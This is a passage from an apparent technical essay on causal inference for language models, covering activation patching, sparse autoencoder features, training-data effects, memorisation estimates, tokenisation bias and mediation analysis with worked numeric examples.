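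More generally, Wu and colleagues attribute these directions to the geometry of a network's states. Activations vary along many directions, which can include ones that later layers cannot read. Makelov and colleagues concede that when their small network is described in rotated coordinates, the illusory direction takes the place of $h_3$. They defend their choice of units by pointing out that attention heads and MLPs have turned out to do different jobs in real models.

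Both sides agree that the patches change the output, but they disagree about whether this shows that the layer carries the information in normal operation. For the MLP, the −8% result is good evidence that the layer as a whole does not pass on the order of the names. Two directions in the layer could still both carry this information and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely, partly because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

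Tanyel and Ayvaz later explained when patching part of an activation can have more effect than patching all of it. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. The sum is exact in the three-value network.

| Direction patched | Change in hidden values | Change in output |
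|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(2, 2, 0)$ | +4 |
| $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(2, -2, 0)$ | −4 |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | $(0, 0, 4)$ | +4 |
| Everything | $(4, 0, 4)$ | +4 |

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2's MLP, one direction had an effect of 46.7% and the whole had an effect of −8%, so the rest had an effect of about −55% if the approximation holds there.

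DAS is often trained with an objective that rewards ever larger effects, so it tends to select directions whose effect would be partly cancelled by the rest of the state, which it leaves unpatched. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on film reviews with a small Qwen model. At the last state before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching to the other review. The learned direction had three times that effect. When they changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the effect of switching the input, the learned effect came close to that target in fourteen models. The training objective thus largely explains the excess, and a larger effect is not in itself better evidence that a direction carries the concept. Researchers who report the effect of a learned direction should also report the effect of patching the whole state, which requires no training.

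### Features that change with the dictionary

A *sparse autoencoder* provides directions to edit. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few *features*, which are directions from a long learned list called the *dictionary*. People name a feature by examining the texts that activate it, then set its value to zero or increase it to see what changes.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Six features, such as "blue" and "square", can describe images that combine three colours and three shapes. A larger dictionary may instead contain a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square". Training favours the nine combined features because each image then needs one active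 feature instead of two.

"Turn off blue" is a single edit in the first dictionary. In the second, it requires turning off "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", and each of these edits would also remove the shape. The same description therefore covers treatments with different effects because of a setting the researcher chose before looking at any feature.

Leask and colleagues found signs of this in language models. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. Others made it worse by duplicating what was already there. Some of these duplicates closely resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features, as "blue square" resembles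 both "blue" and "square". They also trained a second autoencoder on a dictionary's feature directions, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Setting a given feature in a given dictionary to zero is still an exact edit with a definite effect, but these results count against describing it as removing a basic unit of the model's computation. Leask and colleagues doubt that even larger dictionaries would produce a unique list of such units, and recommend trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task.

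### Total cholesterol

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described the general problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Doctors once knew only the total. A proposal to raise a patient's total cholesterol is ambiguous, because the effect on her heart depends on which kind goes up.

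Suppose a patient has 130 units of LDL cholesterol and 50 of HDL, and her risk score is LDL minus HDL, or 80. Raising her total cholesterol from 180 to 200 increases the score to 100 if the added cholesterol is LDL, but lowers it to 60 if it is HDL. A researcher who didn't know about the two kinds of cholesterol could run a trial of one diet correctly and still get a result that doesn't hold for another.

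This is again the problem of treatment versions, but here the manipulated variable is a function of more detailed variables that the researcher may not know exist. Spirtes and Scheines ask when data still allow reliable predictions if some manipulations may be ambiguous in this way. "The model's estimate of how harmful a request is" could be ambiguous just as total cholesterol is. If the estimate depends on several activations, one edit might raise those that respond to violent words and another those that respond to the user's stated intent, and the two edits might lead the model to refuse different requests.

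Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, connect such cases to the relation between potential outcomes and structural causal models. Structural models obey a rule called *composition*. If $W$ would equal $w$ anyway when $X = x$, then setting $W$ to $w$ as well makes no difference:

$$W_x(u) = w \;\Rightarrow\; Y_{x,w}(u) = Y_x(u).$$

Potential outcomes alone need not obey composition. Suppose a drug sets a patient's total cholesterol to 180, the value it already has, by lowering LDL to 110 and raising HDL to 70, and her risk score falls from 80 to 40. A structural model containing only total cholesterol and risk could not represent this, but one that also includes LDL and HDL can. Ibeling and Icard prove more generally that every potential-outcomes model, even one that violates composition, is an abstraction of another model that structural equations can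 represent. An abstraction is a coarser description, as total cholesterol is of LDL and HDL.

For a network, the detailed structural model is already available. Overwriting an activation with its own value changes nothing, so composition always holds for exact edits. It can fail for edits to concepts, and a simple test can detect some failures. Suppose a researcher has a patch meant to set a patient's apparent gender. She can copy it from one prompt about a woman into another. If the patch carries gender and nothing else that matters, the diagnosis should stay the same. If the diagnosis changes on 9% of such prompts, and on 12% when the source patient is a man, most of the apparent effect probably comes from something else in the patch. A patch that passes the test might still not carry gender, because it could carry another property that differs between the men and the women in her prompts.

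### Whether the choice of variables is subjective

Causal methods take variables as given. They can estimate the effect of total cholesterol, but the researcher has to decide whether to measure LDL and HDL instead. Some people conclude that the choice of variables is irreducibly subjective, because checking whether a direction in a network's activations means "harmful" always ends with a person judging examples. Bleher writes that "any assignment of semantics is necessarily ours" and describes a network that sorts points by the signs of two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. A neuron that responds to $x$ represents one feature, and a neuron that responds to $x + y$ represents a mixture, but these descriptions could be reversed in rotated coordinates.

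This is right about the labels, since no calculation on the weights will produce the word "harmful". Leask and colleagues likewise call the choice of dictionary size subjective. But the effect of an exact edit doesn't depend on the label. In the first example, setting the neuron to zero lowers the score by 6 whether its discoverer thinks it represents anger or punctuation.

Some choices of variables are better than others. LDL and HDL are better than total cholesterol for predicting heart disease because their effects stay the same across diets and drugs, while the effect of total cholesterol depends on how someone changes it. Researchers can compare candidate variables for a network by checking whether different edits that set a variable to the same value have the same effect, and whether those effects hold on new prompts. The architecture also limits the choice. A typical MLP applies a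 nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' inputs would usually change what the network computes. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, or only weak ones, so the choice of coordinates there is more a matter of convenience.

The remaining uncertainty is partly about which question to ask. Miller and colleagues can't determine from GPT-2's weights whether deciding that a name comes next is part of the task, but a researcher can state which question she means, and readers can then judge her answer. Disputes about labels are often testable. If one person thinks a direction represents harmful requests and another thinks it represents rude ones, they can try polite requests for poison and rude requests for recipes. They may still disagree about whether some requests are harmful, and further experiments on the network won't settle that.

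## Interventions on training

Unlike an edit to a finished network, a change to training is hard to undo. Suppose a developer adds mathematics textbooks to the training data, and the finished model scores 71% on a reasoning test. To find out what it would have scored without the textbooks, she would have to train a second model. A single training run for the largest models occupies tens of thousands of processors, so developers usually train a model of that size only once, and one potential outcome is again unobserved.

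The fourth-grader's school could not have recovered her other test score, but the developer could save the initial weights and train from them again without the textbooks. For a small network and fully deterministic software, the argument about running a model twice applies here too, and a researcher can observe both outcomes. For a large model, the second run costs too much, and even a developer who can afford it may get a model that differs for reasons unrelated to the textbooks.

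### An effect averaged over runs

Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. A program generates these random choices from a number called the *seed*, and a different seed gives a different model from the same data. Reusing the seed doesn't fully remove this variation. Adding textbooks changes the size of the dataset, so the same seed usually shuffles it into a different order, and the runs with and without textbooks train on different text from the first batch onward. Rounding differences between processors can also make two runs with the same seed produce different models.

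König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, therefore define the effect of a change to training as a difference between two expectations:

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = E[y(a) \mid \psi] - E[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi].$$

Here $\psi$ is the training recipe, $a$ is the change to it, and $y$ is the outcome, such as a test score. The symbol $\emptyset$ means the developer leaves the recipe unchanged. The effect is specific to the recipe, so the same textbooks may have a different effect under another one.

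König and colleagues count the random seeds as part of the recipe. Read literally, the expectation therefore covers only the variation that remains once the seeds are fixed, such as rounding differences. A developer who wants to know whether training on textbooks helps in general, rather than with one particular seed, has to average over seeds as well.

Estimating this average can take many runs. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one run with textbooks scores 3 points higher than one run without them. The standard error of the difference is $1.5\sqrt{2}$, or 2.1 points, so the 95% interval is about −1.2 to 7.2 points. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 18 runs of each kind. Asking each model more test questions would not help, because the unit is the training run.

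### Four kinds of validity

Since hardly anyone can afford 36 runs of a large model, researchers use cheaper substitutes. König and colleagues judge these substitutes by four kinds of validity, taken from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's book on social-science experiments. Suppose the developer trains a model with 1 billion weights on the textbooks, sees a gain of 3 points, and wants to draw a conclusion about a model with 90 billion.

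| Kind of validity | What she has to establish |
|---|---|
| Statistical | The 3 points are more than the luck of a few runs |
| Internal | The textbooks caused the gain, and not some other difference between the runs |
| External | The larger model would gain as well |
| Construct | The treatment and the score she used match the ones in her question |

The distinction between the last two is partly conventional. König and colleagues use "external" when the question stays the same but the recipe or unit changes, and "construct" when using a treatment or outcome that takes fewer resources changes the question.

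### Smaller models and cheaper treatments

A *proxy model* is a scaled-down version of the model that the developer cares about. She can train many of them, with and without the textbooks, so statistical and internal validity are fairly easy to secure. What she has to assume is external validity. If $\psi'$ is the small recipe, she needs

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi').$$

In practice, a researcher can often learn from small models even if the effect is not the same in large ones, provided that it changes with size in a predictable way. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to small models, that predicts an outcome for larger ones. Some scaling laws work very well. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek's accurate prediction of the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But several studies have found that scaling laws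 fail when the mixture of training data changes, and another found that small models are no longer reliable for choosing data once other training settings change.

Suppose the textbooks add 6 points to the score of a model with 100 million weights, 4 points at 1 billion and 2 points at 10 billion. At 100 billion, the gain would be 2 points if the effect has levelled off and zero if the trend continues. Further experiments on small models can't determine which is right. An ability that appears only above a certain size is even harder to predict, because it can't be measured in smaller models.

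A researcher can also keep the large model and replace the treatment. Many researchers study what a model memorizes from its training data by *fine-tuning* a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of documents, often for several passes. Ordinary training usually uses each document once and may then continue through billions of others. Repetition makes a model more likely to leak private text, and models typically forget text from early in a single pass. König and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate the leakage from ordinary training. A developer who relies on these experiments may sacrifice performance for unnecessary protection.

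### Comparing published models

Other researchers compare existing models instead of training new ones. They treat each published model as a unit, its documented training recipe as the treatment, and its test score as the outcome. Nobody assigned the recipes at random, so a causal conclusion requires exchangeability.

König and colleagues use calendar time to show how comparisons between existing models can mislead. Newer models reach a given test score with much less computing power than older ones. They have newer architectures, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the tests. The release date is linked to both the architecture and the data, so newer architectures would look better even if they contributed nothing.

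Suppose a new architecture adds 2 points to a model's score and training on test-like data adds 15. Two of ten older models were trained on such data, and so were eight of ten newer models with the new architecture. The newer models then score 11 points higher on average, of which 9 come from the data. Comparing models trained on the same kind of data would recover the 2 points, but developers often don't disclose what they trained on. If every newer model had used test-like data and no older one had, positivity would fail, and the two effects could not be separated even with full disclosure.

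One remedy is to fine-tune all the models on test-like material before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that such training explains much of the apparent progress. König and colleagues point out that this changes the question from what the original training achieved to how well each model adapts to the test.

Selective publication can bias the comparison too. Some companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. If ten equally good variants have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points above the variants' true level. Any feature common among these companies' models will then seem to improve performance.

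Models may interfere with one another, for instance if one developer trains on text that another developer's model generated. The average effect over many families of models may not match the effect on any particular recipe, just as the drug's average effect did not match its effect on any of the four patients.

### Documents as units within one run

A single training run contains millions of smaller events that resemble experiments. The model trains on some documents and not on others, so a researcher can treat each document as a unit, its inclusion in training as the treatment, and the model's performance on that document as the outcome. This gives her a large sample from an existing run, without paying for a new one.

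A researcher who controls a training run can randomise which examples the model trains on. In privacy audits, Steinke and colleagues insert *canaries*, artificial examples that a coin flip assigns either to the training data or to a held-out set. Suppose there are 1,000 canaries, and an auditor guesses from the finished model's behaviour which ones it trained on. Random guessing would get about 500 right, give or take 32, so 600 correct guesses would be strong evidence that the model retains information about individual examples. A drawback is that canaries change the training data, and according to König and colleagues, some kinds have lowered a model's accuracy by up to 5%.

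Randomisation secures exchangeability but doesn't prevent interference between documents. Every document in a run changes the same weights, and the model uses those weights to process every other document. Training on one news report about an election will probably improve predictions of another report about the same election. Strictly speaking, SUTVA is therefore false for documents. König and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to this violation.

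How much interference matters depends on the claim. In the canary audit, interference can't produce a false alarm, because nobody could guess the coin flips better than chance if they made no difference to the model. But the number of correct guesses may depend on how many canaries share the run, so it may not measure how well the model would memorize a canary inserted alone.

### Memorisation and parallel trends

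Researchers who study an existing model can't flip coins. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorisation as the effect of training on a document on the model's ability to predict that document. They measure this ability by the *log-likelihood*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. Let $Y_s(x; g)$ be the log-likelihood of document $x$ after training step $s$ if the model trained on $x$ at step $g$, and let $Y_s(x; \infty)$ be its value if the model never trained on $x$. The unit-level effect is

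$$Y_s(x; g) - Y_s(x; \infty).$$

Only the first term is observed. Some earlier work counted a text as memorised if the model could continue it word for word from its opening. This in effect set the second term to zero, because it assumed that the model could not have done so without training on the text. That assumption is reasonable for a long and unusual passage, but a model could complete a list of the months without having seen that particular list.

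Lesci and colleagues use *difference-in-differences*, a method from economics, to estimate the average effect of training over the documents that the model is trained on at a given step $g$. The method compares the change in average log-likelihood for these documents with the change for held-out documents that the model is never trained on.

| Documents | Before step $g$ | At step $s$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
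| Read at step $g$ | −5,000 | −4,900 | +100 |
| Held out | −5,050 | −5,000 | +50 |

The groups differ by 100 at step $s$, but half of that difference existed before the model read any of the documents. The documents it read also improved by 100, but the held-out documents improved by 50 over the same period. Subtracting the held-out documents' improvement from that of the documents the model read leaves an effect of 50. Spread over about 2,000 tokens, this makes each token roughly 2.5% more probable.

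With a bar for the average over a group, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{g,s} = \big[\bar Y_s(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar Y_s(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

It relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without training on them, the documents read at step $g$ would have improved as much as the held-out documents did. Writing $G$ for the step at which the model actually read a document, with $G = \infty$ for those held out, we have

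$$E\big[Y_s(x;\infty) - Y_{g-1}(x;\infty) \mid G = g\big] = E\big[Y_s(x;\infty) - Y_{g-1}(x;\infty) \mid G = \infty\big].$$

The left side is a counterfactual change, so the data cannot confirm the assumption. The assumption is weaker than exchangeability because it allows the two groups to start at different levels. The method also assumes *no anticipation*: training on a document has no effect before the training happens. Economists worry about anticipation because people react to policies they expect, but a batch cannot affect a network before the network is trained on it.

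Subtracting the earlier measurement can also make the estimate more precise. If a document's log-likelihoods before and after training have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is a fifth of what a simple comparison of the two groups would give. Subtraction adds noise if the correlation is below 0.5.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of public models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. Pythia's developers released the training data in order, along with copies of the weights saved during training. Lesci and colleagues measured memorisation of 16,300 sequences of text (a sequence may combine several documents) at 96 points in training. The larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest retained nothing detectable. Much of what a model memorised had faded by the end of its first pass through the data, and the text it was trained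 on last left the strongest trace. The pattern of memorisation in the model with 410 million weights predicted that in the largest model fairly well. For developers who must train on sensitive text but don't want the model to retain it, Lesci and colleagues recommend placing it early in training.

They also conclude that the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, helps to determine memorisation, though the evidence for this is weaker. Memorisation immediately after training on a text was strongest when the learning rate was high. But in every Pythia model the rate rose briefly and then fell, so it changed along with the stage of training, and these runs can't separate the two effects.

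Lesci and colleagues do not list the absence of interference among this method's assumptions, but interference can bias the estimate. If training on a batch improves the model's predictions of all English text equally, there is no bias, because the subtraction removes the improvement shared with the held-out documents. But the improvement may be uneven. Pythia's developers removed near-duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out set. If the model trains on close copies of some held-out documents, its predictions of those documents improve for a reason that doesn't apply to most of the training documents, and the estimate of memorisation will be too low. The estimate also doesn't describe what would happen if a developer removed the whole batch, because the model would then also lose the general improvement that the subtraction removes.

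A more obvious method is to train several models with a document and several without it, then compare the averages. This gives the effect of one document averaged over training runs, whereas difference-in-differences gives the effect in one training run averaged over documents. Lesci and colleagues prefer difference-in-differences because it concerns the particular model being studied. A person who wants to know whether that model memorised her medical record needs the effect of one document in one run, which neither method provides.

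### A cutoff in the vocabulary

Before a language model reads any text, a program called a *tokeniser* splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains "hello", the model reads the word as one token. Otherwise, it may read "he" followed by "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much a string's presence in the vocabulary affects the probability that the trained model gives to its characters. Each model trains with only one vocabulary, so this probability can be observed either with a given string in the vocabulary or without it, but not both. Comparing strings inside the vocabulary with strings outside it would be misleading, because tokenisers choose mostly common strings.

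A popular kind of tokeniser builds its vocabulary one entry at a time. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins the pair into a new token, and repeats. This ranks the candidates, and the developer stops at a round number $K$, which was 32,000 in Lesci and colleagues' main experiment. The string in 31,990th place enters the vocabulary and the one in 32,010th place doesn't, although they are about equally common.

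*Regression discontinuity* uses such cutoffs. The researcher plots the outcome against rank and looks for a jump at the cutoff. The main assumption is *continuity*. If every string near the cutoff had been in the vocabulary, the average outcome would have changed smoothly with rank, and likewise if none had been. A jump is then the effect of getting in. Lesci and colleagues took a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff and fitted

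$$Y(v) = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{r_v}{1000} + \tau W_v + \text{error}.$$

Here $Y(v)$ is the average log-probability of string $v$ in the contexts where it occurs, $r_v$ is its rank, and $W_v$ is 1 if it is in the vocabulary and 0 if not. The line's slope accounts for the gradual change with rank, and $\tau$ is the height of the jump.

For a model with 57 million weights, the average log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for strings in the vocabulary and −10.60 for strings outside it. This jump of 2.88 means that being in the vocabulary makes a string's characters nearly 18 times as probable ($e^{2.88}$). For a model with 850 million weights, the jump was about 1, a factor of 2.7. The estimate for the small model was unstable in windows of fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

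A perfect model would show no jump, since it would give the characters their true probability regardless of how the tokeniser split them. An untrained model that treats all tokens as equally likely would show a jump of at least 10.4, the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size (32,000), because a string outside the vocabulary takes at least two tokens instead of one. In the small model, the jump fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps of training and then slowly grew, even as the model's overall predictions improved.

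Lesci and colleagues assume SUTVA but identify one way it fails. If "hello" enters the vocabulary, the tokeniser stops splitting the word, and the model is trained on the token "he" less often. Treating "hello" therefore affects the outcome for "he". To reduce this interference, they left out any string that is part of a longer string in the vocabulary. This deals with the most direct overlap, but some interference remains because all tokens still share the model's weights and their probabilities must sum to one.

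The estimate also applies to strings near 32,000th place and may not apply to very common words, although Lesci and colleagues found the trend on each side of the cutoff nearly flat and suggest that the result extends further. They used the same seed in every experiment, so comparing model sizes doesn't show how much the jump would vary from run to run. The small model, with only 57 million weights, is small enough to retrain, so someone could check the method directly by moving a few strings across the cutoff and training again.

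### Removing one training example

People often ask which training example is responsible for something a model does. The usual definition compares the trained model with one trained without that example. If $\theta(D)$ is the set of weights that training on dataset $D$ produces, and $m$ is some measurement of the model, then the *influence* of example $z$ is

$$m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z)),$$

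where $D \setminus z$ is the dataset without $z$. Measuring this for every example takes one retraining per example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes such retraining as typically infeasible, which is why researchers use *influence functions*, a method from the statistics of the 1970s.

An influence function asks how the weights would respond if the example counted very slightly less, and then extends that response in a straight line to complete removal:

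$$\theta(D \setminus z) \approx \theta(D) + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_z.$$

$N$ is the number of examples, $\nabla \ell_z$ shows how the model's error on $z$ changes with each weight, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average error.

A model with one weight shows why the influence function is an approximation. Suppose the model learns the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. Removing the 10 changes the average to 2. If the error on each number is half the squared distance, then $H$ is 1 and $\nabla \ell_z$ is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the influence function predicts $4 - 6/4 = 2.5$. It underestimates the change because it extrapolates linearly, whereas each further reduction in the 10's weight moves the average more than the one before, as the other numbers gain relative weight. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted change would be only 0.1% too small.

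Neural networks add a more serious problem, because the standard derivation assumes that the error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Lesci and colleagues point out in their memorisation study that these conditions typically fail for language models, and that the estimates can be badly biased. König and colleagues class reducing an example's weight as a proxy for removing it, so construct validity is also in question.

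The definition is flawed because it treats $\theta(D)$ as a single set of weights, when training on the same data with another seed gives a different set. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the distribution of models that training could produce with the example to the distribution without it. Suppose four runs with an example all score 50, and four runs without it score 40, 40, 60 and 60. The average is the same, so the effect is zero under König and colleagues' definition. But removing the example makes the result much less predictable, which matters to a developer who plans to train only once.

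To capture such changes, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also measure the change in variance and the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far the scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example the distance is 10, because each score moves by 10 points. When they fitted curves to a small artificial dataset, removing one point changed the average prediction most, while removing a different point changed the distribution most. Removing the second point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain.

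They avoid retraining by using *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the steps of a training run and calculates how slightly reducing one example's weight would have changed each step. Repeating this for several runs gives an approximate distribution of models trained without the example. In a test on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the predicted distribution was closer to the results of real retraining than the original distribution was. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long training, even if the error has many low points. This partly answers the objection about a single lowest point and may explain why influence functions often work better than their derivation suggests. But both methods extrapolate from a slight change in weight, and the tests comparing their predictions with retraining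 used small networks.

Knowing both distributions exactly would not show whether a document caused a particular model's behavior. Suppose 30% of training runs that include a certain document produce a model that gives dangerous instructions, and 10% of runs without it do. If a company's model was trained with the document and gives such instructions, the probability that the model would not have done so without the document is between 67% and 100%, by the same reasoning as for randomly sampled answers. If the company kept its seeds and the order of its data, it could train again with only that document left out and everything else in its place. That would answer the question for one document, but it would require another full training run.

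## Direct and indirect effects inside a network

Retraining a model without a document can show whether the document changed the model's behaviour, but not which parts of the network carry the change to the output. Likewise, replacing "nurse" with "man" in a prompt changes the pronoun that a language model predicts next, but the replacement alone doesn't show how much of that change passes through one attention head. *Mediation analysis* divides the effect of a treatment into an *indirect effect*, which passes through a chosen mediator, and a *direct effect*, which reaches the outcome by any other route.

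### Dividing an effect

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013; first published 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug's total effect includes the aspirin's effect. The manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and wants to know how well the drug would then work.

$Y(t, m)$ is a patient's outcome if she receives the drug and takes a dose $m$ of aspirin, and $Y(c, m)$ is her outcome at the same dose without the drug. The *controlled direct effect* is $Y(t, m) - Y(c, m)$. A trial that randomises both the drug and the aspirin can estimate the average of this effect. But that average doesn't answer the manufacturer's question, because patients would still take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons.

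*Natural* effects let the mediator vary from person to person. Let $M(t)$ and $M(c)$ be the amounts of aspirin that a patient would take with and without the drug. Then

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(t, M(c)) - Y(c, M(c)),$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(c, M(t)) - Y(c, M(c)).$$

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes only the aspirin she would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, she doesn't get the drug but takes the aspirin she would have taken with it.

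Natural and controlled direct effects can differ a lot. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when she receives a drug, and the drug works for her only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on her is zero, because without the drug she would have taken no aspirin. Its controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at an ordinary dose is that it cures her.

### An outcome that needs two conditions

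The outcome $Y(t, M(c))$ is harder to observe than an ordinary missing potential outcome. The fourth-grader's school could have seen either of her two scores by choosing the corresponding programme. But no choice of treatment reveals $Y(t, M(c))$, because a patient who receives the drug takes $M(t)$, and nobody knows how much she would have taken without it. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, argue that natural effects go beyond the fundamental problem of causal inference because they join two "logically incompatible" states.

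Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, show that even a trial that gives each person both conditions in turn cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions if it randomises only the treatment. To separate them without such assumptions, the experimenter would have to record how much aspirin the patient takes when she is not given the drug, return her to her original state, give her the drug, and make her take the same amount of aspirin.

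Researchers usually rely on an assumption called *cross-world independence*:

$$Y(t, m) \perp M(c) \quad \text{for every } m,$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". The amount of aspirin that a patient would take without the drug must tell us nothing about how she would do on the drug at any fixed dose. If nothing confounds the treatment, mediator and outcome in the ordinary sense either, then

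$$E[Y(t, M(c))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid S=t, M=m]\, P(M=m \mid S=c),$$

where $S$ is again the condition received. The formula takes the outcomes of treated patients at each dose and weights them by how common that dose is among untreated patients.

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe a case where this assumption fails although the others hold. The treatment is knee replacement, the mediator is walking speed, and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a gene that damages natural knees and causes bad scars after surgery. The gene affects only walking speed without surgery and only scarring with it, because the gene can't damage an artificial knee. It therefore never confounds speed and quality of life within either condition, but it links the speed a patient would have without surgery to the quality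 of life she would have with it.

An extreme example shows the error. Suppose half the patients carry the gene. Without surgery, carriers walk slowly and everyone else walks at normal speed. After surgery, speed no longer depends on the gene, and only non-carriers who walk at normal speed have a good quality of life. If every patient had surgery but walked at the speed they would have had without it, all the non-carriers, or 50% of patients, would have a good quality of life. The formula gives 25%, because half of the surgical patients at normal speed do well and half of the untreated patients walk at normal speed. Randomising both surgery and walking speed would not reveal the error. As with randomly sampled answers, we could estimate how many patients would walk at normal speed without surgery and how many would do well with surgery at normal speed, but not how many belong to both groups.

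Andrews and Didelez found smaller errors with less extreme values. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula was wrong by at most 4 percentage points over the range they considered plausible. That can still be a large share of a small effect. In one case, the true direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7. Without the assumption of cross-world independence, the data in that case would have been compatible with any direct effect from −42 to 57 points.

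The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the assumption "fundamentally metaphysical", because no experiment can validate it. Naimi and colleagues also doubt that natural effects are useful for policy, and recommend controlled direct effects instead. For example, women on hormone therapy have more mammograms, which detect more cancers, but no health service could give untreated women exactly the mammograms they would have had on the therapy.

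Pearl answers that the manufacturer's question is practical. Robins and Richardson (2010) show in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that answers of this kind work by tacitly adding variables to the causal model. If one ingredient of the drug causes the headache and a different one treats the disease, the manufacturer can run a trial without the first ingredient, and the natural direct effect becomes an ordinary treatment effect. This replaces an untestable assumption with a claim about ingredients that experiments can test. Statisticians remain divided, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) attempts to recover natural effects from assumptions about one condition at a time.

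### The same outcome as an ordinary run

In a network, a researcher can observe $Y(t, M(c))$ directly, for example when the treatment is writing "man" instead of "nurse" and the mediator is the activation of one attention head.

1. Run the control prompt and store the head's activation, $M(c)$.
2. Run the treated prompt, but replace the head's activation with the stored value.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and record the output, which is $Y(t, M(c))$.

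This procedure, called activation patching, meets both requirements of the trial that was impossible on patients, because the researcher can restart the network and set the mediator to a recorded value. If the network is frozen and deterministic, she therefore doesn't need to assume cross-world independence. A feature of the prompt may affect both the head's activation in the control run and the network's response in the treated run, as the gene affected both walking speed and scarring, but the patched run already includes that connection.

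Patching also avoids a more common difficulty. In studies of people, a variable that responds to the treatment and then affects both mediator and outcome generally makes natural effects impossible to identify, even if the researcher measures it. Every layer before the head is a variable of this kind. But the researcher doesn't have to infer the missing outcome from other data, since she can compute it. (The patched network may still be in a state that no prompt would produce, as with other edits.)

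A small example shows the calculation. Let $T$ be 1 for the treated prompt and 0 for the control prompt, and suppose that

$$M = 2T, \qquad Y = T + M + TM.$$

| Run | $T$ | $M$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treated | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Treated, with $M$ from the control run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Control, with $M$ from the treated run | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The total effect is $5 - 0 = 5$ and the natural direct effect is $1 - 0 = 1$. The indirect effect depends on which run receives the patch. Copying the treated activation into the control run raises the output from 0 to 2, an indirect effect of 2. Copying the control activation into the treated run lowers the output from 5 to 1, an indirect effect of 4.

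### Why the parts need not add up

The direct effect of 1 and the indirect effect of 2 add up to 3, although the total effect is 5. The missing 2 comes from the term $TM$, which contributes only when the prompt and the mediator both change. Patching into the control run leaves this interaction out of the indirect effect. Patching into the treated run includes it, so the sum is exact:

$$\underbrace{Y(t, M(t)) - Y(c, M(c))}_{5} = \underbrace{Y(t, M(c)) - Y(c, M(c))}_{1} + \underbrace{Y(t, M(t)) - Y(t, M(c))}_{4}.$$

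Pearl proves this identity in a slightly different form. If $Y$ were $T + M$, with no interaction, both directions of patching would give 2, and the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total of 3.

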